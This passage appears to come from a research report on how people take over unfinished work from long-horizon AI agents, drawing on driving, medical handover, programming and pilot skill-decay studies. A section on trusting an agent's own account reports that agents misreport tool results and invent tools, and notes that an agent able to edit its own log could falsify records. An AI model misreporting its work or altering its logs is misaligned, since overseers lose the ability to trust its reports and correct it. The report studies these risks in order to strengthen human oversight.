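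Seven seconds is a common time budget in experiments, but the studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate recommend anything from 5 to 15. They propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need and set the budget accordingly:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer.

The buffer is extra time for prediction errors and for carrying out the manoeuvre without rushing. From the tabulated studies, Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. The first action thus comes less than a third of the way through the recommended time budget, which is the sum of the two. For the time condition for a handback, this means that the person still has much of the orientation and nearly all of the action left to do when the measured takeover time ends.

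The six-second buffer depends heavily on which budgets experimenters chose to try. In eight of the eleven studies in the table, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so these studies could not show where extra time stops helping. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that results improve as the budget grows and then decline gently, partly because a driver may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. They leave it to future experiments to measure this curve.

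The average takeover time is a poor guide to how much time drivers should be given. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers in dense traffic had seven seconds to take over and took 3.41 seconds on average, less than half the time available, with a standard deviation of 1.39. Response times usually have a long tail on the slow side. If these times followed a log-normal distribution, a common model for such tails, about one takeover in 50 would take more than seven seconds. That would be a serious failure rate for a car that hands back control every day, and the calculation counts only the time to the driver's first action.

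Regulators have dealt with drivers who are slow to respond by requiring a second fallback in case the driver does not take over. UN Regulation No. 157 sets the conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads. As adopted in 2020, it requires the car to issue a transition demand, telling the driver to take over, early enough for a safe transition. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing down in its lane with the aim of stopping. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, but may start at once if the car or the system has a severe failure. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing.

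Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in Zhang's data, but some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers would have taken longer. The rule allows for this by requiring the car to make itself reasonably safe if the driver does not respond in time. Amendments in force since 2023 raised the maximum permitted speed from 60 to 130 km/h. At that speed, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, so it must detect the need for a handback a long way ahead or be able to deal with the danger itself.

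An agent's operator could copy this sequence by having the system alert a named person, wait for an answer and, if none comes, automatically pause the agent and withdraw its permissions. Pressing a button marked "accept" should not count as an answer.

### Taking over decisions

People who take over from an agent mostly have to make decisions, not perform a practised movement like steering. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested a closer case in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, where participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that draws recommendations from stored rules. Some decided for themselves, some chose with the system's advice, and others left the decisions to the system to varying degrees. The experimenters then made the system fail, so everyone had to decide alone.

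In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people who had left the decisions to the system took longer to decide after it failed and had lower situation awareness. They perceived the relevant facts about as well as people who had not relied on the system, but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to a shift from active to passive processing of information, and Pampel and colleagues apply the same explanation to drivers. People who kept some control over the decisions lost less situation awareness. The experiment was small and tested one simple task in a laboratory, but it supports the concern that a person can follow an agent's progress display without understanding it.

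*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) examined 18 experiments. It ranked automation by degree, which rises as a machine moves from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions, and as the machine does more of the work at any one stage. Higher degrees of automation improved performance and reduced workload while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation performed worse and had poorer situation awareness. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the bigger they are, the harder they fall".

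The losses were most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and chose actions. Long-horizon agents choose thousands of actions without asking. If the pattern holds for them, an operator who needs a capable human fallback might do better to let the agent collect evidence and compare options while a person makes the main choices. That would sacrifice much of the agent's speed, which is usually why the operator wanted an agent.

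The pattern may not hold for experts doing complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. They argue that the evidence for the effect is weak in complex work. In a separate exchange with David Kaber, they also doubt that anyone can deduce performance in a reasonably complex system from experiments on simple ones, which they think differ from complex systems in kind and not just in degree.

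Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, reply that features of the simulation, its measures and its results limit the conclusions it can support. As their title indicates, they accept that the degree of automation made no difference in the simulator but deny that this refutes the lumberjack effect. Their objection is reasonable because the effect is a trade-off in which people gain during normal operation and lose after a failure, so an experiment in which they gain little provides little evidence about the loss that comes with the gain. Failing to find a difference among experts, who are hard to recruit in large numbers, also doesn't show that no difference exists.

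Jamieson and Skraaning's result still matters because their participants and tasks were closer to real work than those in a short laboratory game. It suggests that professionals who know a system well may keep track of it even when it does more for them. The result is less reassuring for a company whose human fallback has never worked on the task, or whose agents work in ways its experts have not seen before. The dispute leaves open how much an expert loses by handing decisions to an agent. The 18 experiments did not measure that loss, so citing them as if they had would be misleading.

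### Why the seconds don't scale up

The experiments do not show that recovery takes a fixed fraction of the time spent away, so they do not support such a rule for agents. Zhang and colleagues could not analyse how long the automation had been driving, because many studies did not report it.

A driver who takes over can see most of what matters, including the road, the other cars and the instruments. Driving is approximately Markovian, meaning that what can happen next depends largely on the present state, such as the position and speed of the vehicles, and not on how it came about. The driver therefore has much the same things to find out whether the car has driven itself for three minutes or three hours, apart from the effects of boredom and fatigue.

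The visible state of an agent's work leaves out much of what a person needs to know to take over. Suppose an agent has spent nine hours trying to find out why a weather model's temperatures slowly drift upwards. The person who takes over can open the current code at once, but it may not show that the agent has already ruled out rounding errors, or that a strange-looking constant compensates for a faulty sensor. Without that history, the person may repeat the agent's tests or remove the constant and make the drift worse. Each extra hour of agent work can add to what the person needs to know.

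Takeover time, as measured in driving experiments, also means little for agent work. A programmer might type a command within three seconds of an alert, which would be an excellent time in a driving experiment but would show only that the programmer was at the keyboard. A useful measure for agent work would run until the person makes sound decisions about the task, and an experimenter would first have to define what counts as sound. Driving researchers face a mild version of this problem. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of how well a takeover went but no accepted standard for combining them.

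The driving results are uncertain outside the laboratory. Only five of the 129 studies Zhang and colleagues analysed used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which is less than half the figure from the experiments. Zhang and colleagues suggest that simulators may correctly show which conditions slow people down even when the measured times are wrong.

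Participants also knew that they would have to take over, often several times. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, and Eriksson and Stanton's requests came only 30 to 45 seconds apart. Someone whose agent has run without trouble for four months has much less reason to expect a handback. All the drivers could already drive, so these experiments don't show how well someone would take over after losing the skill or without ever having had it. Each driver also had only one car to deal with, whereas a person in charge of 16 agents may receive several handbacks at once.

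### Patterns that may carry over to agents

Nobody in these experiments took over from a long-horizon agent, but some of the patterns in the results are more useful than the measured times. The variation between people is probably the safest pattern to rely on. If takeover times differ more than tenfold among 26 people doing the same familiar task, an operator should not plan agent handbacks around the average engineer. The orientation time in the time condition should be based on slow cases, including those in which the first person alerted never answers.

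Practice is promising for a similar reason. Drivers were one second faster at their second takeover, a large gain on an average of 2.72 seconds, without becoming better drivers. They had presumably learned what the alert meant and what to do with their hands. A team could rehearse handovers by stopping an agent that is working normally and having someone continue its work. The first rehearsal would probably expose obstacles unrelated to skill, such as missing passwords. It is unknown whether later rehearsals would also shorten the time needed to understand an unfamiliar task, because the drivers already understood theirs.

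Planned handbacks may also help. Merat and colleagues thought it impractical to switch off a car's automation at regular intervals to keep the driver involved. An agent can much more easily stop at the end of each stage of a project, when the person's knowledge of the project is only a few hours out of date. Stopping too often, though, could cause the same fatigue as constant approval requests.

Time pressure is likely to do harm both when drivers take back control of a car and when people take over work from an AI agent. A hurried driver brakes too hard, and a hurried engineer might restore an old version of a database before checking what that would erase. A fast reflex is worth much less after an agent fails than it is in driving, because the right first move depends on what the agent was doing, while braking has roughly the same effect on every trip. Where the work can wait, the alert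 should make that clear, because people who know they have time tend to use it.

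## Studies of picking up unfinished cognitive work

A person who takes over paused work has to learn where the task stands and why, even if they have plenty of time. Researchers have mostly studied the easier case of people returning to their own work after an interruption. A newcomer will usually need at least as long to get oriented as the person who started the work, so these studies suggest a minimum orientation time for a handback.

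### Returning to one's own work

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, explain why people lose their place in a task. A goal, in their theory, is a mental representation of an intention, such as a programmer's plan to check how a function handles dates. Earlier theories often assumed that memory keeps suspended goals in order and returns the right one when needed, as a computer would. Altmann and Trafton treat goals like any other memory. Each goal has a level of activation, and the most active one directs what the person does next. They calculate activation as

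m = ln(n / √T),

where n is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind and T is the time since they formed it.

Suppose the programmer brings her goal to mind 20 times in two seconds, about as fast as the model allows. With time in seconds, the goal's activation is 2.65. A colleague then interrupts her, and she doesn't think of the goal again. Ten minutes later its activation is −0.20. The goal is still in memory, but any goal she has just formed in the same way will be more active, so she will retrieve the newer one.

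A cue can make an interrupted goal active again, but only if the person had the cue and the goal in mind together before the interruption. For example, an error message can remind a programmer of her plan to check the dates if she was looking at the message when she made the plan. Altmann and Trafton tested the theory by simulating how people solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving disks between pegs while remembering several nested goals.

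Experiments on interruption support the theory. Hodgetts and Jones interrupted people who were solving a similar puzzle. Participants lost less time if they had a moment to take in visual cues before the interruption, but changing those cues afterwards made it harder to recall the goal. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis found in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* that people took longer to resume after longer and more demanding interruptions.

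The delays in such experiments last seconds. Parnin and Rugaber expected delays of minutes in real programming, which they studied in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*. They analysed nearly 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers, counting a pause of 15 minutes or more as the end of a session. For each session that included editing, they measured the edit lag, the time from the programmer's return to the first change to the code.

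Programmers made their first edit within a minute in only 10% of these sessions and took more than half an hour in about 30%. *Programmer Interrupted*, an article on later work with much the same data, gives the delay as 10 to 15 minutes, which doesn't show how widely it varied.

Parnin and Rugaber could follow 12 programmers' movements through the code in detail, and these programmers rarely carried on where they had stopped. They made their first edit without looking elsewhere in 7.5% of sessions, and typically visited several places first, seven on average. They continued with the last piece of code they had edited in only 17% of sessions, but the last edit was a good cue in those sessions, since they started within a minute 35% of the time.

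Parnin and Rugaber call their figures upper bounds, because the recordings do not show whether a programmer was resuming an old task or thinking about a new one. The first edit is also an imperfect sign of recovery, as is a driver's first touch of the brake.

Programmers prepare for interruptions mainly by writing notes. In *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, DeLine and Parnin (2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes in several media. But programmers seldom record small steps in formal tools. Parnin and Rugaber report that in November 2008, 11,206 users of one programming environment viewed a task list, but only 22 created a subtask. An agent's trajectory records small steps automatically.

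### Taking over from another person

A cue such as an error message can remind a programmer of her goal and plan, but a colleague who never had that goal learns from it only that something is wrong. He needs someone to state the goal and explain the plan.

Hospitals deal with this problem at every change of shift, when one doctor hands patients over to another. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014), researchers introduced a standard handover called I-PASS at nine children's hospital units in the United States and Canada. The outgoing doctor says how ill the patient is, summarizes the case, lists what to do, and gives plans for what might go wrong. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points so that both can notice a misunderstanding.

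The researchers compared six months before the programme with six months after it, matching the time of year. They reviewed 10,740 admissions.

| Outcome per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Diagnostic errors | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

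The falls in total errors, preventable harm and diagnostic errors were statistically significant, but the small changes in unpreventable harm and medication errors were not. Handovers became more complete but took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

Because the study had no comparison hospitals, something other than the new handover could have reduced the errors. Starmer and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because unpreventable harm hardly changed and the handovers themselves improved. But handovers improved at all nine hospitals and errors fell significantly at only six, which complicates their argument. The nurses who looked for errors knew whether the programme had started, although the physicians who classified each suspected error did not.

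The programme combined the standard format with workshops, practice sessions, feedback from senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so the study can't show how much the format would achieve on its own. A later study introduced I-PASS at 32 hospitals, including hospitals for adults (Medical Xpress, 2022). Harvard Medical School reports that adverse events fell by almost half.

Perhaps the most useful part of I-PASS for agent work is that the incoming doctor repeats the main points, which tests whether they have understood. Someone taking over from an agent could explain the task to a colleague, who would compare the explanation with the trajectory. But two and a half minutes would rarely be enough. Both doctors have similar training, the patient is there to examine, and the outgoing doctor expects to hand over. An agent, by contrast, may stop without warning after designing a program in a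 way nobody else has seen.

### Whether documents can carry the reasons

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur was more pessimistic about handing over programs. In his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*, he argued that programmers' main product is their understanding, which he called a theory. A programmer who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the activity it serves, why each part is the way it is, and how best to fit in a new requirement. The code and its documentation record only some of this understanding.

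Naur's best-known example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. A second team wanted to extend it. The team had the annotated code, extensive design documents and advice from the original programmers. Even so, several of its proposals ignored facilities already in the design and instead relied on patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. The original programmers saw the problem at once and proposed simple solutions that fit the existing structure. Naur concluded that a new team could not rebuild a program's theory from documents alone, and that it might do better to write the program again.

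This is a single case, and the people who judged the newcomers' proposals had designed the original. Independent evidence supports a weaker version of the claim, that important reasons often exist only in people's heads. Parnin and Rugaber cite observations at Microsoft in which programmers who had the code in front of them often could not continue because they needed information from colleagues who were busy.

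*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on inherited code with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, the experimenters randomly assigned each of a new group of developers one of the resulting programs to extend without AI.

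The developers who inherited AI-assisted code did not differ significantly from the others in how long they took or in the quality of their code. Borg and colleagues measured quality partly with CodeHealth, a score that falls when code contains patterns known to make it hard to understand, such as deeply nested conditions. A further analysis suggested that any benefit from the earlier use of AI was small at most and highly uncertain. In the first phase, the median time to finish had been 30.7% lower for developers with AI.

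The experiment is mild evidence against a strong reading of Naur, because developers could extend a program without help from the people who wrote it. But it didn't test Naur's comparison, because everyone in the second phase inherited a stranger's code. The results show whether AI assistance made that code harder to change, not how much faster its author would have been. CodeHealth also might not detect the failure Naur described, since a patch can be short and readable and still ignore the program's design. Naur feared harm that builds up over many changes, and each developer in the experiment worked on one task.

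An agent's unfinished work is harder to take over than these programs were, because the first developers had completed their feature and a person had directed the AI throughout. Borg and colleagues ran the study in late 2024, before coding agents became common. Many participants also took breaks, so the researchers relied largely on those participants' estimates of their working time.

Evidence from whole projects is less reassuring. Borg and colleagues describe a 2026 study by He and colleagues of 806 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The study compared how projects changed after their developers adopted Cursor, an AI programming tool, with how other projects changed over the same period. Projects that adopted Cursor produced code much faster, but the code became more complex and automatic checks raised substantially more warnings. He and colleagues conclude that early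 productivity gains tend to give way to a maintenance burden.

These two results can both be true. A small feature written with AI may be no harder to extend than one written by hand, while a project that adds code faster becomes harder to understand as the code accumulates. The second effect matters more for long-horizon agents, because the person taking over may inherit many hours of additions at once. But the study by He and colleagues examined adoption of a tool and did not time anyone taking over an agent's work.

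Naur's argument also applies differently when the original worker is an agent. A programmer leaves with years of experience that she never wrote down. Much of what an agent learned about a particular task passed through its context as text, so a full trajectory can preserve more than a departing colleague's files would. The person taking over still has to work out an understanding of the program from that text, because by Naur's account someone can have all the facts about a program and still not know how to change it well.

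### Agents taking over from agents

In experiments with AI models, researchers can vary the handover notes while keeping the unfinished work the same. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) introduced HSC-Bench, a set of 1,039 tasks in which one model (the receiver) takes over from another. All six receivers were models, so the results do not show how well people would do.

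In 300 of the tasks, the receiver inherits a coding agent's investigation of a software problem after ten steps and has to identify the relevant lines of code. The score combines precision, the share of the lines it names that are relevant, with recall, the share of relevant lines it names:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect score is 1. The other 739 tasks are artificial situations in which the receiver continues a conversation, processes an order, or keeps a progress report on coding work. Each task has 8 to 17 yes-or-no requirements, such as respecting a choice the user has made or not repeating a completed step.

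Li and colleagues gave each receiver one of two handover notes of equal length. One was a recent transcript, which reproduced the end of the record word for word. The other was a structured state, in which another model, GPT-4.1, organised the facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work from the whole record.

Structured notes helped every receiver find relevant code, raising F1 by 0.114 to 0.162, but the best score was only 0.263. The notes helped largely because important files had often appeared early in the investigation. Where the agent had already come across relevant files, the notes kept 93.0% of their locations on average, compared with 12.6% for the recent transcript. These percentages depend only on the text, so a person who read only the last few pages of a trajectory would miss the same locations.

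On the tasks that required continuing the work, structured notes raised the average score of five of the six receivers. The score of the sixth, Kimi K2, fell from 82.8 to 79.5 out of 100, although it met every requirement on more tasks than before. Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a wider range of information:

| What GPT-5.4 received | Average score | Tasks with every requirement met |
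|---|---|---|
| Prose summary | 87.3 | 42.8% |
| Recent transcript | 89.7 | 44.7% |
| Structured state | 92.8 | 52.1% |
| Full history | 94.5 | 57.9% |
| Correct state of the task | 98.3 | 85.3% |

Prose summaries did worst, although a person would probably ask for a short narrative. The length limit had cut off some of the summaries, and the structured notes for the coding tasks had benefited from extra information about what the report should contain. Li and colleagues therefore analyzed separately 429 tasks where neither problem arose, and the structured notes still scored 3.0 points higher. The advantage may come from the choice of information, the layout, or both.

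Even with the full history, GPT-5.4 failed at least one requirement on 42% of the tasks. It did much better when Li and colleagues told it the correct state directly. Access to the record solved only part of the problem, because the model also had to work out from past events what was currently true. A person reading a trajectory has to do the same, but far more slowly.

The gain from structured notes also depends on what counts as success. When Li and colleagues added a requirement that the receiver report an order's status correctly, only GPT-5.4 still completed more tasks with structured notes than with the transcript. The estimated effect became negative for the other five models, but was clearly different from zero only for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Structured notes can evidently preserve most facts and still cause the receiver to get an important one wrong.

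Receivers occasionally ignored information in the notes. In 19 tasks, both types of note stated plainly that an address update was complete. The six receivers repeated the update in two of 114 attempts with structured notes, and never with the transcript. Even rare repeats would be harmful if the action were a payment rather than an address update, so an operator should check what a receiver does next as well as what the notes contain.

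Structured notes also helped different models on different tasks. They improved the score of at least one of the six receiving models on 536 of the 739 tasks, but improved all six scores on only 48. If models differ this much, a company cannot assume that notes designed for a model will suit an engineer. It could test this by giving several engineers the same interrupted task with different notes and measuring how soon each makes sound decisions.

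### Whether to believe the agent's own account

GPT-4.1 wrote the notes for HSC-Bench from a record of work it had not done itself. In an ordinary handback, the agent that did the work is the most convenient author of the notes, but its account may not match what happened. Mitchell and colleagues review evidence that agents misreport the results of the tools they use and invent tools that do not exist. They cite work by Yin and colleagues, who found that efforts to improve models' reasoning made such errors more common. This is worrying for handbacks because operators most want a model that reasons well when tasks are long.

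HSC-Bench provides some evidence on how accurately receivers report completed work, although its tasks were artificial. Receivers correctly reported completed actions in 87.3% of checks when given structured notes, compared with 77.3% when given the recent transcript. They kept to the permitted number of updates in about 95% of checks in both cases. Their actions were therefore somewhat more reliable than their reports, and a reader who trusted the reports would sometimes be wrong about which work was finished.

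A person can rely on some of an agent's claims more than others. If the agent reports that all the tests pass, the person can run them again. If it says it rejected a method because it was too slow, the trajectory should contain a measurement of its speed. Without one, the explanation might be a guess or something the agent came up with afterwards. The claim that it considered no other method is harder to check, because the trajectory records only the reasoning the agent wrote down.

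Checking an agent's account against the recorded commands and results works only if separate software recorded them, because an agent that can edit its own log could change those records too. Summaries written during the work are not necessarily safer than one written at the end. Li and colleagues point out that when one model's output becomes the next model's input, a false statement that a step is complete could lead a later model to skip that step. The same could happen to an agent that relies on its own earlier summaries, and several of them may repeat the original mistake by the time a person takes over.

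There is little evidence on whether such accounts help people. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) describes a prototype in which a second program monitors an agent and, when it detects trouble, gives a person a summary of what the agent was trying to do and why it stopped. The success rate was 75.8% without the monitor and 83.6% with it. But the system handed over in only three of 517 monitored runs, and only one of those three succeeded, so handbacks can't explain the improvement. All 517 runs together took 0.06 seconds, so no one could have read a summary in that time.

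### A half-finished migration

An invented example shows where the information for a handback would come from. An agent is moving an online shop from one payment provider to another. The shop has 60 files of payment code, and after 11 hours the agent has changed 34 of them. Its operator then stops it because refunds are failing in tests, and a programmer takes over.

| What she needs to know | What the files show | What the trajectory shows | What neither shows |
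|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | The shop will use the new provider | The operator's instructions and deadline | Whether the manager would accept a delay to make refunds safer |
| The present state | 34 files use the new provider and 26 the old one | Test results, and two settings the agent changed on the provider's website | Whether someone has changed those settings since |
| The decisions | Refunds wait in a queue | The agent also considered sending refunds at once | Whether the finance team can accept the wait |
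| The reasons | A comment about a limit on requests | An error message from the provider's test service | Whether the live service has the same limit |
| What has failed | Nothing, because the agent undid those changes | Two earlier designs and their errors | Why the second design failed, which the agent never found out |
| What remains | 26 unchanged files | The agent's plan for them | Which of the 34 changed files contain errors that the tests miss |

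If the company had kept the code but deleted the trajectory, the programmer would not know about the two failed designs and might try both again. She also wouldn't know about the settings on the provider's website. Restoring the old code would leave those settings in place, so she should look for changes outside the files before she undoes anything.

Better notes from the agent would not fill the last column. The manager and the finance team have some of that information, and the programmer can ask them for it. But nobody yet knows why the second design failed or which files contain hidden errors, so she has to investigate the program herself, as she would have if the agent had never worked on it.

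She also has to decide how much of the finished work to trust. If checking each changed file takes 15 minutes, she will spend eight and a half hours on the 34 files before she repairs the refunds or starts on the remaining 26. She may do better to follow Naur's advice and start again without the agent's code, using the trajectory mainly as a list of what did not work. She can do that only if she still knows how to do such a migration without an agent.

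## Measurements of skill after practice stops

A programmer who takes over a half-finished payment migration from an AI agent may have left such work to agents for a year. Her performance with an agent is weak evidence of whether she can still do the work alone. Researchers have tested pilots, doctors, students and programmers without their usual tools, but the results described as "deskilling" have quite different implications for a person taking over from an agent.

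### Losing a skill, never acquiring it and making less effort

Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, analysed what user interface designers write online about AI. They say deskilling may occur when reliance on technology reduces a person's existing skills or prevents new ones from developing. This definition covers both a statistician who has forgotten how to choose a model and a junior colleague who never learned because an agent always chose. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training, use "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill and call the failure to develop one "never-skilling". They add "mis-skilling", in which a learner acquires a flawed ability that looks like real learning.

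People may also try less hard when a tool is there to help. FutureEd, an education think tank, reported in 2026 on an experiment in which teachers' use of AI harmed their students' learning. Alp Sungu, the study's lead author, suggested that the teachers were delegating work to the AI. Their ability to teach may not have declined.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, offers a notation that keeps these effects apart. K₀ is what a person can do without AI before a period of using it, K₁ is what they can do without AI afterwards, and Y is the quality of the work they produce in the meantime. The change in ability is

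ΔK = K₁ − K₀.

ΔK is negative for someone who has lost a skill. For someone who has failed to acquire one, ΔK is close to zero, or at least smaller than it would have been with practice. Reduced effort can lower Y without changing K₁.

How well a person takes over depends on K₁. Reduced effort affects it only indirectly, because the person follows the agent's work less closely and, if the habit lasts for months, may also lose skill. Studies of whether people produce better or worse work with AI measure Y, so they can't show how those people would manage after the agent stops.

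### Airline pilots without their automation

Pilots provide the best evidence on experts who have spent years supervising a machine. Bainbridge predicted that such people would lose their manual skills, but older research on pilots suggested that some skills would last much longer than others. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported training people to fly by instruments and testing them again after four months without flying. They could still read the instruments and work the controls well, but had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of completed steps, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

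Airline pilots, however, still fly. Automation does much of the work, and they are supposed to check it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether checking the automation is enough to keep pilots' skills intact. They recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of 17,844 flying hours. The pilots had spent 73% of that time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg automatically.

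Each pilot spent about five hours in a realistic 747 simulator, arriving at an airport most of them had never flown to. A copilot working for the experimenters carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice. The pilots used the full automation for some stretches and flew by hand for others, either with or without a flight director, a display that indicates how to move the controls. Casner and colleagues tested navigation separately by taking away the flight management computer and having the pilots find their way with charts and radio beacons.

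| Task without the usual automation | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Hold the course on arrival, flying by hand | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Hold the altitude on arrival, flying by hand | 5 of 48 assignments |
| Hold the speed on arrival, flying by hand | 7 of 48 assignments |
| Tune in a radio beacon | 1 of 16 pilots |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 pilots |
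| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Fly the right heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 pilots |

With the full automation, the pilots had made one altitude error and four speed errors in the same number of arrival assignments. They did somewhat worse flying by hand, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only one pilot completed the navigation exercise without a mistake. The others mostly remembered how to use the equipment, since nearly all of them tuned the beacon and flew to it. They made mistakes when they failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. Four pilots read out an altitude from the chart but did not descend to it.

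Casner and colleagues also made three instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings that would have identified the fault. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 said so, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When a blockage made every airspeed reading false, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times. Fourteen correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust.

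Measured against the time condition for a handback, these pilots detected the fault quickly but then had trouble with orientation. Engineers who watch their dashboards carefully may likewise spot a failing agent at once and still not know how to narrow down the cause.

The study is weaker evidence that automation caused these problems. Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before the pilots began flying automated aircraft, or compare them with pilots who had never used automation, so K₀ is unknown. All 16 said they had practised beacon navigation extensively in early training, and none had practised it recently. That makes a loss of skill likely, but the pilots might always have made some of these errors. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so the table does not show exactly how much better hand-eye skills survive than cognitive ones.

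Inattention could explain some of the errors. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts had drifted from the flight 20.0% of the time under full automation and 6.9% when they flew by hand without guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (r = 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight when automation is on lose their cognitive skills through disuse. But the study had 16 pilots and a single session, so the correlations could equally mean that distracted pilots flew badly that day from lack of effort rather than lost skill.

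In *The Relationship between Manual Handling Performance and Recent Flying Experience in Air Transport Pilots*, Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) compared airline pilots with one another and found that recent flying experience helped to predict how well a pilot handled the aircraft manually. According to Casner and colleagues, the pilots were rusty but made few errors that mattered operationally. The correlation fits the idea that practice preserves skill, but pilots who already fly well by hand may also choose to do it more often.

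The contrast between kinds of skill probably matters more for agent work than the error rates. Software engineers and researchers have little hand-eye skill to preserve. Someone who takes over from an agent has to track which steps are complete, decide what comes next and work out why something failed, and these abilities seemed weakest in both groups of pilots.

### How far unused skills fade, and how fast they return

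*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles, across many fields, in which people learned a skill and then did not use it. Performance fell further the longer people went without practice. After more than a year, average performance had dropped by 1.4 standard deviations (d = −1.4). If the original scores followed a normal distribution, the average person would have fallen below about 92% of them. People lost less on physical tasks than on cognitive ones, which agrees with the results from pilots.

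These figures can't predict how much a particular engineer's skill will have faded. Volunteers who train for an afternoon and are tested months later have had far less practice than an engineer with 15 years of experience. Few professionals stop work completely when they start using agents. They may still read code, discuss designs and fix small faults, and it is unclear how much of their ability this preserves. The pilots in Casner's study flew an average of 623 hours in the year before the test, yet had trouble with the parts of flying that a computer normally did.

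A low score after a long break also makes a skill look more thoroughly lost than it may be. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in the 1880s by memorising lists of meaningless syllables and relearning them later. He measured what remained by the time he saved:

savings = (original learning time − relearning time) / original learning time.

After 20 minutes, Ebbinghaus could relearn a list of syllables in 58% less time than he first needed. The saving was 34% after a day and 21% after a month. He was his own only subject, and memorizing syllables is unlike professional work, but relearning time can show differences between people that an ordinary test would miss. A database engineer who is out of practice and a salesman who has never seen a database might both fail to repair one today, but if both spent the next week studying, the engineer would probably be useful much sooner.

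The value of this head start depends on the time available. When an agent stops partway through a research project that can wait, an expert has time to read old notes, practise on a copy and recover a good deal of skill. Relearning counts towards orientation in the time condition, so the head start is of little use when a billing run will start in six hours. An operator that relies on lapsed experts should reserve them for work that can stop safely, or test whether they can still do the urgent parts without preparation.

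### Colonoscopies before and after AI

*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of experts working without AI after getting used to it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and their doctors then did some examinations with the system and others without it.

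Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the AI system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the system, so differences between the two periods other than a change in the doctors could explain the result. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients may also have differed. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients even with AI, which was below the earlier rate without it. The doctors may have become worse and the system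 may have made up for only half of the loss, or fewer of the later patients may have had adenomas.

Tsim and colleagues cite this study as their example of skill regressing through disuse, but its design does not support so strong a reading. Even if AI did cause the drop, three months is a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have become used to a marker appearing on the screen and searched less actively when it was absent. That habit would still be dangerous in a takeover, but doctors might correct it much faster than they could relearn lost knowledge.

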